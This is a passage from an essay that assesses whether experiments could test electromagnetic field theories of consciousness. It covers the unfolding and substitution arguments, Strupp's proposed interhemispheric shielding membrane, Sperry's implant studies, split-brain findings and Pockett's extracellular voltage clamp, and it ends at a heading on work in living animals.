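In *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) call for a science that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. According to a blog summary, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think it is fair to use what we know about a human's internal structure when comparing a person with a black box. Usher (2021) also opposed the argument, in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*.

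One serious objection is that the same reasoning would rule out functionalism, which Doerig and colleagues want to protect. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Most functionalists would deny that it has a mind like ours, because it does not process information as we do. But if only behaviour counts as evidence, they have no better grounds for saying so than integrated information theorists have for saying that a feedforward network is not conscious.

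Another objection, which concerns the fourth premise, is that researchers could begin with healthy humans, whose reports they have reason to trust, and treat brain measurements as evidence alongside those reports. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that scientists can measure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They add that if integrated information theory were true, consciousness would have no causal power, so we could not trust even our own reports of it, although the theory starts from what people report about their experience.

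The charge that reports would be untrustworthy also applies to a field theory in which conscious fields never influence behaviour, but not to McFadden's theory, or to Pockett's if the field acts on nearby neurons. The objection to the fourth premise seems right to me as a matter of ordinary scientific practice, but it helps field theorists less than it helps others, because the brain measurements they would need to tell apart have nearly always changed together.

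### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the problem to nearly all theories of consciousness. When researchers test a theory, they collect a dataset o. One part of it, oᵢ, describes the internal workings of the system, and the theory uses this to predict an experience, pred(o). Another part, oᵣ, contains the reports, from which the researchers infer an experience, inf(o). The theory fails if the inferred experience is not among those it predicts:

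inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

If the data a theory uses to predict experience can change while the subject's reports stay the same, two systems can give identical reports even though the theory predicts incompatible experiences for them. Researchers infer the same experience for both systems from their reports, so at least one prediction must be wrong. If such a pair exists for every possible report, either the theory is false or every inference from reports is mistaken.

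A theorist could avoid this by making the prediction depend entirely on the reports, so that oᵢ = f(oᵣ). Behaviourists do this when they equate consciousness with behaviour. But then nobody needs an experiment to check whether predictions and reports agree, and Kleiner and Hoel show that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify.

In a test of a field theory, oᵢ would be a map of the field and oᵣ would be the subject's answer. A perfect field-only manipulation changes the map without changing the answer, which is the kind of substitution Kleiner and Hoel describe. We would then have to reject either the field theory or the subject's answer. The experimenters could work this out without running the experiment.

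The argument is weaker against a theory like McFadden's. He expects important changes in a living brain's field to alter firing, and so sometimes to alter reports, but a report does not show exactly what the field is doing. Reports and field measurements are therefore only partly dependent on each other, so experiments on brains can still count against the theory. The difficulty returns if researchers compare brains with computers. Kleiner and Hoel object to restricting tests to humans, because this would mean ignoring an animal that behaved as if in pain when a theory predicted no pain. A field theorist could include animals, whose brains also generate fields, but would still have to discount a computer's reports.

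Other sciences usually have two independent ways to check such a relationship. Physicists can calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and compare the result with a thermometer reading. Experience has no equivalent of the thermometer, because the same physical system produces both the brain recordings and the reports.

Neural identity theories face this problem too if something without neurons could give the same reports. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies the argument to functionalism by replacing a program with the shortest program that computes the same function. In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) argues that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Even if Ganesh is right, this would only protect functionalism from one argument, not show whether the field matters.

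### Ways round the obstacle

Experimenters could learn more by recording both from the region where they change the field and from the areas that carry signals from there toward the report. Nobody has done this while changing only the field. Experimenters would need to compare when neurons spike as well as how often, since a weak field may only make a spike earlier or later. If activity in the first region stayed the same while later firing and the report changed, theorists who identify the experience with that first activity would have to explain why the subject denied having it. But the electrodes would sample only a small fraction of the cells, so unrecorded neurons could have carried the change. If the field changed a great deal but later firing and the report did not, this would count against a theory in which that part of the field shapes what people say, though it would not refute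 one in which the field has no influence on reports.

Experimenters could make a positive result more convincing by cancelling a quarter of the field, then half, then three quarters, while the subject rates the loudness of a tone. In ordinary recordings, the field may predict ratings better than a sample of spikes does simply because it reflects the activity of many more cells. Once experimenters change the field from outside, it no longer accurately reflects that activity. If the ratings still followed the remaining field at every level of cancellation, but not the changes in local firing, it would be hard to dismiss the field as a by-product. The field could still be a cause of the later firing that produced the ratings. The ratings need not fall smoothly, because McFadden expects the field to recruit large numbers of neurons only above a threshold.

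The timing of a manipulation can show the order of events. Experimenters could switch off part of the field at different moments after a sound and see when this affected the report. They should time the manipulation themselves rather than ask subjects when the sound disappeared, because later events easily alter people's judgements of timing. If the field changed first, then the firing, and then the report, this would support the view that the field helps to cause the report. But McFadden and a neural theorist who accepts ephaptic coupling could both expect this order.

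No-report methods replace the subject's answer with an involuntary sign, such as the characteristic jerking of the eyes when people watch a moving pattern. Researchers first check that the eye movement matches what people say they see, then record only the eyes. This helps to separate the brain activity involved in seeing from that involved in answering. *Where's My Consciousness-Ometer?* (Hunt et al., 2022) describes several experiments with delayed reports or none in which awareness correlated with an EEG wave that peaks 200 to 250 milliseconds after a picture appears, but not with the P3b, a later part of the P300. These findings weaken Poom's case for linking the start of experience to the P300, but the earlier wave also comes from neural currents, so it fits neural theories as well as field theories.

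Eye movements do not remove the obstacle, because they too depend on firing. Kleiner and Hoel point out that researchers using a no-report method still have to infer experience from data. Researchers could try to avoid relying on firing by using EEG as their sign of experience, and Hunt et al. suggest that EEG and MEG measure consciousness directly if it resides in the field. But researchers who used EEG this way to test field theories would be assuming that those theories are correct, and using spikes instead would mean assuming that they are wrong. Checking each measure against earlier reports would not settle which to use, because those reports came from people whose field and firing changed together. No-report methods can show that a result does not come from the act of reporting, but not which measure to trust when an experiment changes the field or the firing without changing the other.

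Finally, experimenters could undergo the manipulation themselves. Hunt et al. begin their account of how we judge consciousness with our own, the only case each of us knows directly, and an experimenter might hope to notice a missing sound without relying on someone else's report. But if none of the experimenter's neural activity changed, the loss would leave no trace in memory and the experimenter's report would be the same. If some activity did change, the experimenter would be in the same position as any other subject. An expert might still give a more useful description than most patients could. Someone who later remembered hearing the tone but being unable to say so would have good evidence that the manipulation had blocked the report and not the experience. If they instead remembered the tone fading while their thoughts and speech stayed clear, that would be good evidence that the experience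 itself had changed, though not that the field had been the experience.

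## Shielding one part of the brain from another's field

Electrodes and coils change the brain's field by adding currents, and those currents act on neurons too. Strupp doubts that anyone can avoid this, because a current that alters ion concentrations outside the cells will probably also alter the flow of ions at synapses. Strupp therefore proposes blocking the field as it passes from one half of the brain to the other, instead of adding currents, but nobody has run this experiment.

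### Strupp's membrane

A deep cleft, the interhemispheric fissure, separates the brain's two hemispheres. The nerve fibres connecting them pass beneath the fissure, mostly in the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million axons. A surgeon could therefore slide a thin sheet into the fissure without cutting any connections.

Strupp would do this during an operation that the patient needs anyway and stays awake for. The team would briefly insert an electrically shielding membrane into the fissure and look for changes in the patient's experience and behaviour. Strupp suggests another site, the lateral sulcus, which is the groove that separates the temporal lobe from the lobes above it.

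In Strupp's version of field theory, consciousness needs the field of the whole cortex, because each quality of experience gets its character from its contrast with all the others. Blocking the field between the hemispheres with a membrane should then split the patient's consciousness in two, or at least restrict it, or cause a disordered state such as dissociation or delirium. Strupp thinks the effect could be even stronger than that of cutting the corpus callosum. If consciousness depends only on wiring, the membrane should have no effect on it. Strupp accepts that finding no effect would challenge the idea of a single field that integrates the whole cortex.

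It isn't clear how anyone would detect a split. In the usual tests, the patient sees a word or picture on one side of the visual field and has to name it or compare it with something on the other side. An intact corpus callosum would still carry the information between the hemispheres, so the patient would pass unless losing the field also changed how some neurons fired. Delirium would be easier to notice, but surgery and sedatives can also cause it.

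### What a sheet does to currents and fields

Strupp attributes the unity of experience partly to the electrostatic forces between charges. But in salty fluid, ions of opposite charge gather around each ion, so its field fades within about a nanometre. Only the voltages that membrane currents produce in the tissue reach much further, and a sheet that stops those currents from spreading also stops the field.

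A plastic sheet blocks current well. At 40 Hz, a film 0.1 mm thick passes only about two millionths of the current that a centimetre of brain tissue would pass at the same voltage. But the sheet can go no deeper than the corpus callosum, so current can still flow underneath it.

More of the field gets round the sheet when the edge is nearer. If a small source and a point directly opposite it are each 5 mm from the sheet, the direct route between them is 10 mm. With the nearest edge 40 mm away, the shortest route round the sheet is about 81 mm. Since a dipole's field falls with the cube of distance, roughly 1/500 of the field that would reach the point without the sheet would still arrive. With the edge only 5 mm away, the route is 14 mm and about a third would arrive. These crude estimates suggest that the sheet would work well high in the fissure and badly just above the corpus callosum.

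A metal sheet, by contrast, stays at nearly the same voltage across its whole surface, so it removes the fine pattern of the field. But current can enter one face and leave by the other, so an unconnected piece of foil still passes on roughly the average voltage. Strupp calls the proposed shielding "Faraday isolation", but a sheet in the fissure does not completely enclose a region, as a Faraday cage must.

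Both kinds of sheet also disturb the field on the side where it originates, but in opposite ways. A large insulating sheet in effect adds a mirror image of each source, while an ideal conducting sheet subtracts one. If experience changed in the same way with both sheets, the likelier cause would be the loss of the other hemisphere's field. If it changed with only one, experimenters should suspect the disturbance near the sheet.

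Neither sheet does much to slow magnetic fields. A conductor weakens an oscillating magnetic field to about 37 per cent over a distance called the skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / πfμ)

Here ρ is the conductor's resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency. For copper at 40 Hz, δ is about 10 mm. Foil 0.1 mm thick would weaken the field by about 1 per cent at most, and by less at lower frequencies.

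Strupp counts magnetic forces and induction among the ways the field integrates information, so after a null result someone could argue that the magnetic part had passed through the shield. That argument would be weak because the induced electric field would be tiny compared with those already in the cortex. A magnetic field of 1 nanotesla, far stronger than anything MEG picks up outside the head, induces an electric field of only about 6 billionths of a volt per metre if it oscillates at 40 Hz across a region 10 cm wide. McFadden reports electric gradients of up to about 20 volts per metre in the cortex.

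### How much field there is to block

A sheet of tissue called the falx already hangs in the fissure between the hemispheres. It is a fold of dura, the tough membrane that lines the skull, and is roughly 1 mm thick. For much of its length, it stops short of the corpus callosum.

Published conductivities for dura range from about 0.03 siemens per metre in some models of the spinal cord to about 0.5 in tables of tissue properties. Brain tissue is around 0.3, so a millimetre of falx resists current about as much as 0.6 to 10 mm of brain, which makes it a weak shield at best. The fluid on either side conducts about six times better than brain tissue and helps current spread along the falx and round its edge. A plastic sheet would block much more current.

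The field that crosses the fissure is weak to begin with, though. Suppose that all the cells in a round patch of cortex on one side act in step, and produce a voltage difference V between the top and bottom of their layer. Straight out from the middle of the patch, at a distance z, the field is:

E = Va² / 2(z² + a²)^(3/2)

where a is the radius of the patch. Take V as 1 millivolt, about the largest voltage McFadden reports from implanted electrodes, and z as 5 mm, a reasonable distance between cells that face each other across the fissure. The field is then strongest for a patch with a radius of about 7 mm, at 0.04 millivolts per millimetre. Larger and smaller patches both produce less. Hunt and MacIver put the weak fields that measurably affect neurons at 0.1 to 5 volts per metre, which is the same as 0.1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre.

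The field's weakness helps the experiment in one way, because removing the field should hardly disturb the neurons. But if the field is too weak to affect firing, removing it cannot change the patient's report, even if the field was part of the patient's experience. The patient will therefore most likely notice nothing, and most theories would predict this, including some in which the field is conscious.

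### Which field theories the membrane would test

If Pockett's theory is right, the membrane should change nothing, because a conscious field that falls off with the cube of distance is 125 times weaker at 5 mm than at 1 mm. The cube law applies to sources that are small compared with the distance. The field of a wide patch falls more slowly, but its fine detail fades faster. If a pattern of voltage repeats every λ millimetres along the cortex, its strength at a distance z is proportional to e^(−2πz/λ). If λ is 3 mm, which is within the range Pockett thinks may matter, the pattern is over 4,000 times weaker at 5 mm than at 1 mm. A shield would therefore have to go into the cortex itself to test Pockett's theory.

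McFadden's theory seems better suited to this test because it involves a field that spans the brain. But Strupp reports that McFadden suspects the corpus callosum carries electromagnetic waves between the hemispheres as well as nerve signals, and the membrane would not block waves travelling that way. Strupp doubts that the corpus callosum carries such waves, since white matter contributes little to the fields that EEG records.

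Other field theorists place the conscious field deeper than the membrane would reach. Lawrence Ward and Ramón Guevara place it in part of the thalamus, a relay structure beneath the corpus callosum. MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, argues that currents from all over the cortex overlap near the thalamus and brainstem, and that the mind may be located in this central field. A null result would therefore count mainly against Strupp's theory and others that need the two hemispheres' cortical fields to join across the fissure.

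### The gold, wire and mica implants

Researchers tried to disrupt the brain's field in animals in the 1950s. Karl Lashley and colleagues put strips of gold foil and gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to short-circuit the currents proposed in Köhler's theory. The monkeys' vision seemed unaffected, and Lashley's team concluded that such currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration". Roger Sperry, a psychobiologist at Caltech, filled the visual cortex of cats with tantalum wires. The wires stayed in for months and had no measurable effect on any visual reaction, including difficult pattern discriminations the cats had learned beforehand. Sperry then inserted insulating mica plates to block the currents. These cats showed some impairment, but control experiments showed that it came from tissue damage, not the insulation.

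MacIver replies that shields on the brain's surface interrupt only the field that points outwards. Because the skull resists current, most of the field should point inwards and escape the shield. As evidence, MacIver cites electrodes deep in the brain, which record signals at least as large as those at the surface. Poom agrees that the implants disturbed only surface waves, and adds that the experiments tested behaviour, not experience. People with blindsight, for instance, respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

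The first part of this reply does not fit Sperry's experiments. Poom describes the mica plates as lying on the surface of the cortex, but Sperry writes that they went in vertically, and the wires filled the visual area. Both were inside the tissue where Köhler expected the currents to flow. Hunt and MacIver have since stopped relying on the field's direction as well. They now write that slowly changing fields are not really "inward" or "outward" but permeate the whole tissue, and that this is why the surface disruption failed. Such a field still changes wherever someone inserts a conductor or an insulator, so their new account does not explain why the cats saw normally.

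A better objection to the metal implants is that slow currents pass poorly between metal and salty fluid, because charge builds up at the boundary. Tantalum also grows a thin insulating layer of oxide. The steady currents Sperry wanted to short-circuit would therefore hardly have entered the wires. The objection doesn't apply to the mica, which was meant to insulate.

Poom is right that normal behaviour does not prove normal experience. But people with blindsight see far less well than other people, and they rarely act on what they cannot consciously see unless someone asks them to guess. Sperry's cats could still make their most difficult visual discriminations with wires in their brains. A field theorist could say that they did so without visual experience, but only if the field in the visual cortex has no influence on visual behaviour. McFadden could not say this, because in his theory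 the field does influence behaviour. The implants are strong evidence against Köhler's theory, and fairly strong evidence against any theory in which the local field in the visual cortex guides behaviour. They provide little evidence about a field that spans the brain.

Another of Sperry's experiments suggests that the visual cortex depends even less on sideways influence of any kind. Sperry sliced the visual cortex of cats in a crisscross pattern, which cut its sideways fibres but left the deeper ones. After four weeks, the most heavily sliced cat performed almost as well as it had before the surgery. A field theorist might suggest that the field bridged the cuts, but the mica plates in the other experiment should have blocked it.

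### What happens when surgeons cut the corpus callosum

Some people with severe epilepsy have had their corpus callosum cut to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. The operation is the reverse of Strupp's experiment, since it severs the nerve fibers but leaves the field free to cross. If fields connect the hemispheres, these split-brain patients should show some sign of it.

In 2017, Yaïr Pinto and colleagues reported that split-brain patients could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, whichever hand they answered with. But the patients could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team described them as one conscious agent with split perception. Strupp suggests that the brain's electromagnetic field may keep such patients unified.

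Pinto's team also discussed a more ordinary explanation. Nerve pathways below the cortex still connect the two sides, and each hemisphere has some connections to its own side of the body, which may grow stronger after the operation. The failed comparisons are also a problem for Strupp, because if a field joined both objects in one experience, the patient should probably have been able to tell whether they matched. Strupp could answer that the field unites experience without passing information back to the neurons, but then the patients' behaviour would not be evidence for a unifying field.

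Evidence from brain rhythms supports the same conclusion. The large, slow waves of deep sleep are normally synchronised across the hemispheres, but according to Strupp, a 2020 study of split-brain patients found that this synchrony is lost after surgery. Generalised seizures also stop spreading to the other hemisphere. Slow waves and seizures produce some of the strongest fields the cortex can generate, and Strupp concedes that even these cannot synchronise the two halves. In brain slices, slow waves have crossed cuts up to 0.4 mm wide without synapses, but the cells on either side of the fissure are about ten times further apart than that.

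Poom proposes that slow rhythms such as alpha and theta could bridge the gap while fast gamma rhythms could not, so patients would keep a single visual space but lose the ability to combine objects within it. But the waves of deep sleep are slower than alpha or theta, and usually larger, yet they don't bridge the gap. Tissue also weakens fields at all these frequencies by about the same amount. Slow rhythms reach further mainly because more cells take part in them at once.

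Sperry's split-brain cats are harder still to reconcile with a field that carries information between the hemispheres. Sperry's group also cut the crossing fibres of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. Cats that learned a task with one eye then had to start again with the other, and could learn opposite answers with the two eyes without getting confused. The same was true of touch. Normal cats that learned to choose between two pedals by feel transferred 70 to 80 per cent of the learning to the other paw, while cats without a corpus callosum transferred none. Their hemispheres still lay side by side with nothing extra between them, so any field that crossed the fissure did not carry the learning across.

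Blocking the field is therefore unlikely to change what a patient with an intact corpus callosum says or does, though a field could still unite experience without influencing neurons on the other side.

### Controls and ethical limits

Anyone who still wanted to run Strupp's experiment would have to separate the effect of shielding from the effect of putting an object between a patient's hemispheres. A trial would need at least the following controls:

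- A sham membrane of the same size, thickness and stiffness, but porous and soaked in salt solution so that current passes through it. Surgeons would have to keep both surfaces wet, because air insulates too, and a drained fissure is already partly shielded.
- A check that the shield works. The team could pass a tiny test current on one side and measure how much of it arrives on the other, with the shield and with the sham.
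- Recordings of spikes and synaptic currents on both sides, and of how quickly signals cross the corpus callosum. Pressing on the brain can slow its blood flow and disturb the neurons without any help from the field.
- A random order of shield and sham that neither the patient nor the person asking the questions knows, with the same level of sedation throughout.
- A specific prediction that both sides accept beforehand, such as a failure to compare things on the left and right. General confusion should not count.

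Swapping one sheet for another would move the brain. Two layers of perforated plastic might avoid this. When the holes lined up, fluid in them would carry current across. Sliding one layer by a few millimetres would close the holes and switch the shield on, while barely moving the tissue.

An ethical trial could shield only the part of the fissure that the operation already exposes, so current would flow round the sheet. No patient needs the whole fissure opened, and opening it could damage the veins that run from the top of each hemisphere to a large vessel above the fissure, which can cause a stroke. The patient would gain nothing from the extra minutes of surgery. If the experiment worked as Strupp expects, the patient would be delirious or divided and unable to say reliably that they wanted it to stop, so the surgeon would need a rule for ending it that did not depend on the patient asking.

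A safer start would be to study people who already have something similar. Surgeons sometimes leave thin silicone sheets with small metal contacts in the interhemispheric fissure for several days to find where seizures begin, while the patient is awake and talking. Silicone is a good insulator, and divided consciousness is not a known complication. This is mild evidence against Strupp's prediction, although the sheets cover only part of the fissure and doctors do not routinely test for subtle changes. Researchers could give these patients the agreed tests with the sheets in place and again after their removal, and compare them with patients whose sheets lie elsewhere on the brain. This would add no surgical risk to what the patients had already accepted.

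## Cancelling the field with electrodes

Testing Pockett's seventh prediction requires electrodes inside the cortex. If experimenters prevent local field potentials (LFPs) in the right area while the synapses there keep working, the experience that goes with those LFPs should disappear. Nobody appears to have tried this on a person, or on an animal trained to report what it perceives. Several laboratories have cancelled or opposed the field in slices of living brain tissue, but the neurons then fired differently or stopped firing, which is the main difficulty for Pockett's test.

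### Pockett's voltage clamp

Physiologists normally use a voltage clamp to hold the voltage across a cell's membrane at a chosen value. Pockett would use the same kind of circuit on the fluid outside the cells. An extracellular voltage clamp would work like this:

1. A recording electrode in the cortex measures the LFP.
2. An amplifier compares the measurement with a command voltage, which the experimenters set to zero.
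3. If the two differ, the amplifier passes current through a second electrode to push the voltage back towards zero.
4. The circuit repeats this fast enough to neutralise the LFP as it arises.
5. The experimenters present a stimulus, such as a touch, and ask whether the subject feels it.

Pockett thinks a single electrode could do both jobs in practice by switching rapidly between measuring and passing current. She would prefer two clamps, one in layers 2/3 of the cortex and one in layers 5/6, but expects that clamping either layer group alone would disrupt the pattern enough to remove the experience. She would start with animals, in the primary sensory area for the stimulus. The clamp would control only the tissue right around the electrode, which she considers an advantage because experimenters could find out which part of the pattern matters most.

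Some simple algebra shows what the circuit does. Suppose the neurons alone would produce a voltage φₙ at the recording electrode, and each ampere of clamp current adds R volts there. If the circuit answers a voltage φ with a current of −Gφ/R, where G is the gain of the loop, then:

φ = φₙ − Gφ, so φ = φₙ / (1 + G)

Experimenters can choose how much of the field to remove by setting the gain. A gain of 1 leaves half of the LFP, and a gain of 9 leaves a tenth. When the gain is high, the clamp current is close to −φₙ/R, an upside-down copy of the LFP that the neurons would have produced without the clamp. Pockett wants to use this current to check that the synapses are still working normally, since the clamp would need a different current if they weren't.

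### Would the synapses keep working?

Pockett expects the clamp to have little effect on synapses because most of the channels that open in response to a transmitter are not sensitive to voltage. She is right about the channels, but their opening is only the first step in a neuron's response.

The voltage across a membrane is the voltage inside the cell minus the voltage outside. Suppose during synaptic input the inside of a dendrite is at −60 mV and the LFP brings the fluid outside to −1 mV. The membrane voltage is then −60 − (−1) = −59 mV. If the clamp brings the fluid to 0 mV, the membrane voltage becomes −60 mV. This assumes that the inside voltage does not change, which is nearly true when the clamp covers a short stretch of a dendrite. If the clamp shifted the voltage of the fluid around the whole cell by the same amount, the inside voltage would shift equally and the membrane voltage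 would not change.

A change of 1 mV affects different channels very differently. The current through an ordinary excitatory synapse depends on how far the membrane is from about 0 mV, so it rises by 1.7 per cent, from 59 units to 60. That supports Pockett. But many excitatory synapses also have NMDA receptors, which magnesium ions block at negative voltages. In a formula that modellers often use, with magnesium at its usual concentration of about 1 millimolar and V in millivolts, the unblocked fraction is:

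1 / (1 + e^(−0.062V) / 3.57)

This gives 8.4 per cent at −59 mV and 8.0 per cent at −60 mV, so the clamp blocks about 6 per cent of the receptors that would have been open. The sodium channels that start spikes are even more sensitive to voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley found that near the resting voltage of a squid axon, sodium conductance grows by a factor of e for roughly every 4 mV rise. At that rate, a 1 mV drop cuts the conductance by about a fifth.

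The clamp current could easily fail to show this. If NMDA receptors carry a quarter of the synaptic current, their current falls by about 4 per cent while the rest rises by 1.7 per cent, so the total changes by only about 0.3 per cent. Pockett's check would suggest, more or less correctly, that the synapses were working normally, but cells close to threshold could still be firing later or not at all. The clamp current also doesn't show which cells are active, since one group could replace another without changing the total.

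Dendrites contain voltage-sensitive channels. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* reports that weak alternating fields set the timing of calcium signals at the ends of dendrites in rat hippocampus. Anastassiou (2011) found that field changes of the size normally seen in an LFP substantially altered the electrical responses of cortical pyramidal neurons. According to *The Spectro-Contextual Encoding and Retrieval Theory of Episodic Memory*, fields below 8 Hz in Anastassiou's study synchronized the spikes of groups of neurons even without synaptic activity. The clamp would remove these effects of the field on neurons.

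The damage should shrink with the size of the LFP. Cancelling 0.1 mV instead of 1 mV would change the sodium conductance by about 2.5 per cent. Pockett also predicts that an LFP must reach some minimum size to be conscious. If a faint touch produces an LFP only just above that minimum, cancelling a small part of the LFP should therefore abolish the sensation. However, small changes in firing also matter most for faint stimuli.

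### Holding a point at zero does not remove the field

The field at a point is the slope of the voltage there, so the voltage can be zero where the field is strong. A clamp with one small electrode can therefore hold the voltage at zero without cancelling the field.

An electrode that both measures the LFP and passes current to cancel it could have a round tip 5 micrometres across, the size Pockett suggests for recording LFPs. It would need only about 9 nanoamperes to cancel 1 mV at its own surface. But the voltage from a point source is inversely proportional to distance, so 25 micrometres from the centre of the tip, roughly one cell body away, 90 per cent of the LFP would remain. Pockett's pattern extends over millimetres, so an electrode this small would barely affect it.

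A second electrode reaches more tissue but creates steep voltage gradients. To cancel 1 millivolt at a recording point 50 micrometres away, a small electrode has to pass about 190 nanoamperes, assuming the tissue conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre used earlier. At the recording point, that current produces a field of 20 millivolts per millimetre, several times stronger than the brain's own fields usually are, so the field there is larger than before even though the voltage is zero.

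Zhang (1992) described a related problem in *Development of an Extracellular Voltage Clamp Technique*, two decades before Pockett's paper. Zhang wanted a clamp for studying ephaptic coupling in epilepsy, and tested one in artificial spinal fluid, with no brain tissue. With two or three clamped electrodes and an extra current to disturb them, the circuit held the voltage steady at the electrode tips, but the voltage between the tips still changed. Charge also built up on the electrodes and made the circuit drift. Zhang concluded that closely spaced wires should work better than point electrodes, because the voltage falls more gradually with distance from a wire.

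Removing the field throughout a piece of tissue is much harder than clamping the voltage at one point. By the general equation given earlier, ∇·(σ∇φ) = −I, the voltage can be zero throughout a volume only if the net current source is also zero throughout it, so electrodes would have to supply a current equal and opposite to the membrane current at every point. Electrodes outside the tissue, such as those on the scalp, cannot do this. Electrodes inside it can do so only coarsely, so they can remove the broad pattern of the field but not the detail around each cell.

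### Cancelling the field in hippocampal slices

Dominique Durand's group at Case Western Reserve University has done the experiments closest to Pockett's proposal. The group studies how epileptic and sleep-like activity spreads through the hippocampus, a folded structure important for memory, where pyramidal cells are densely packed and well aligned.

Durand writes in *Neural WiFi* that the work began when his group removed calcium from the fluid around the cells, which stops synapses from releasing transmitter. Spontaneous activity still spread at about 0.1 metres per second, too fast for drifting ions or transmitter to be carrying it. The activity also kept spreading when the researchers blocked gap junctions, the small pores that link some neurons directly. Mingming Zhang and colleagues reported this for epileptic activity in 2014 and argued that the field was carrying it.

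In 2015, Chen Qiu and colleagues tested whether electric fields alone could carry a brain wave from cell to cell. Case Western Reserve University's *CWRU researchers discover brain waves may spread weak electrical field* describes their computer models and tests on mouse hippocampi. In the models, fields of roughly 2 to 6 millivolts per millimetre were enough. In the tissue, an opposing field slowed the wave considerably.

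In *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (2019), Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues studied waves slower than 1 Hz, similar to those of deep sleep. Applied fields no stronger than the tissue's own could change the speed of these waves or block them. Durand puts those fields at 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre. Rajat Shivacharan and colleagues studied seizure-like activity in *Self-Propagating, Non-Synaptic Hippocampal Waves Recruit Neurons by Electric Field Coupling* (2019). Some of their experiments altered both the field and the space between cells, and in others the waves crossed a complete cut through the tissue.

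In the most relevant experiments, Durand's group adapted the voltage clamp to use feedback from the field in the tissue. It measured that field and generated an opposing one to hold the net field at zero. When they did this in one place, the wave stopped there.

Hunt and MacIver call the 2019 work on cut tissue the first unambiguous proof that ephaptic coupling alone can carry information, and Hunt and Jones consider the Durand group's results the strongest evidence for such coupling. The evidence is good because a cut removes both synapses and gap junctions. But these results make Pockett's experiment harder to interpret. If a field can make the next group of cells fire, cancelling it can stop them from firing, and a neural theorist can then attribute any lost experience to the change in firing.

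Pockett's argument about receptor channels has a further problem. Chiang's slow waves depend on calcium spikes in dendrites, which in turn depend on NMDA receptors, according to a summary by Dickson quoted in *New form of neural communication at a distance* (Bownds, 2019). The field was therefore acting through one of the exceptions to Pockett's rule.

### A clamp that silenced the tissue

Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the local extracellular electric field can suppress the generation and propagation*, used the clamp to prevent seizures from starting. They treated hippocampal slices with 4-aminopyridine, a drug that causes spontaneous seizures. All the epileptic activity began at one end of each slice and spread to the other. They put a recording electrode at the starting point, the focus, and two current-passing electrodes just outside the slice, then held the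 voltage in the focus at zero. Currents of 70 to 250 nanoamperes stopped every seizure and every epileptic spike at both ends. The activity returned as soon as they switched off the clamp. According to an earlier report on slices from four mice, *Extracellular Voltage Clamp Completely Suppresses Generation of Epileptiform Activity In-vitro* (2022), the clamp controlled only the region around the recording electrode.

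So a feedback circuit can hold the voltage near zero at a chosen place in brain tissue with very small currents. But once the epileptic activity had stopped, there was little voltage left to cancel. Pockett needs a clamp that holds the voltage at zero without silencing the cells, which must go on producing currents as usual.

It is also uncertain whether the seizures stopped because the field was gone, since an applied field can quieten neurons without cancelling their own field. In *Electric field suppression of epileptiform activity in hippocampal slices*, Gluckman, Neel and colleagues suppressed epileptic activity in 31 of 33 slices with small steady fields. *Adaptive electric field control of epileptic seizures* describes a circuit that adjusted the applied field in proportion to the neurons' activity. Negative feedback reduced seizures, while positive feedback could induce or strengthen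 them. In Subramanian's experiment, the clamp current might likewise have held the cells below threshold. Repeating the same current at the wrong times would help distinguish these explanations.

A passive method gives some independent support. Levi, Chiang and Durand (2025), in *Suppression of Electric Field Coupled Epileptic Activity*, report that the clamp was sensitive to electrode position, so they tried a thin, perforated film of carbon nanotubes instead. They cut hippocampal slices from mice, confirmed that epileptic activity still crossed the cut, and slid the film into it. The film is so conductive that it short-circuits the field. It stopped all the seizures in three slices and 99.5 per cent of the epileptic spikes in four, and the activity crossed again when they removed the film. No amplifier was injecting current, which makes it more likely that the field itself had carried the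 activity.

A seizing slice is an extreme case, because the drug makes the cells unusually excitable and they fire together, which makes the field stronger. But *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* describes waves that also crossed a cut, though they were too weak to make cells spike and had fields of only about 0.5 to 0.65 millivolts per millimetre. Removing a field can therefore change the voltage in neurons even without a seizure, though a small change might not matter much.

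### Feeding the field back to the cortex

The neocortex, where Pockett wants to place the clamp, has fewer cells in a given volume than the hippocampus. Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick tested its sensitivity to fields in 2010, using slices of ferret visual cortex that produce a slow rhythm by themselves. *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* explains that they first applied fields with the same waveform as fields recorded in living animals, and the rhythm became much stronger. They then connected a slice to a circuit that monitored its activity and generated a field from it in real time. The rhythm became more regular when this feedback added to the slice's own field and less regular when it opposed that field.

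The opposing feedback was a partial version of Pockett's clamp, and it changed how the network behaved. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* gives a threshold of 0.5 millivolts per millimetre for such effects in these slices. Fields of that strength change the voltage in each cell only slightly, but connected cells amplify each other's small changes. In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) estimate that a voltage change of about half a millivolt is needed to alter the slow rhythm noticeably.

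Rebollo and colleagues also tested the tissue's own field. They cut slices of visual cortex in two, left the halves touching, and triggered bursts of activity on one side with drops of glutamate. In 10 of 16 slices, when they changed the rate of the bursts, the rhythm on the other side sped up or slowed down with it. The other half took about 17 seconds to adjust and never matched the first exactly. When they turned one half upside down, the field still crossed the cut but no longer affected the rhythm. They tested this in only three slices, but the result fits the idea that the field acts on cells lying parallel to those that produce it.

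A clamp could therefore change the timing of when groups of cells fire together without changing their average firing rate. A neural theorist could then attribute a change in experience to the change in timing.

### Work in living animals

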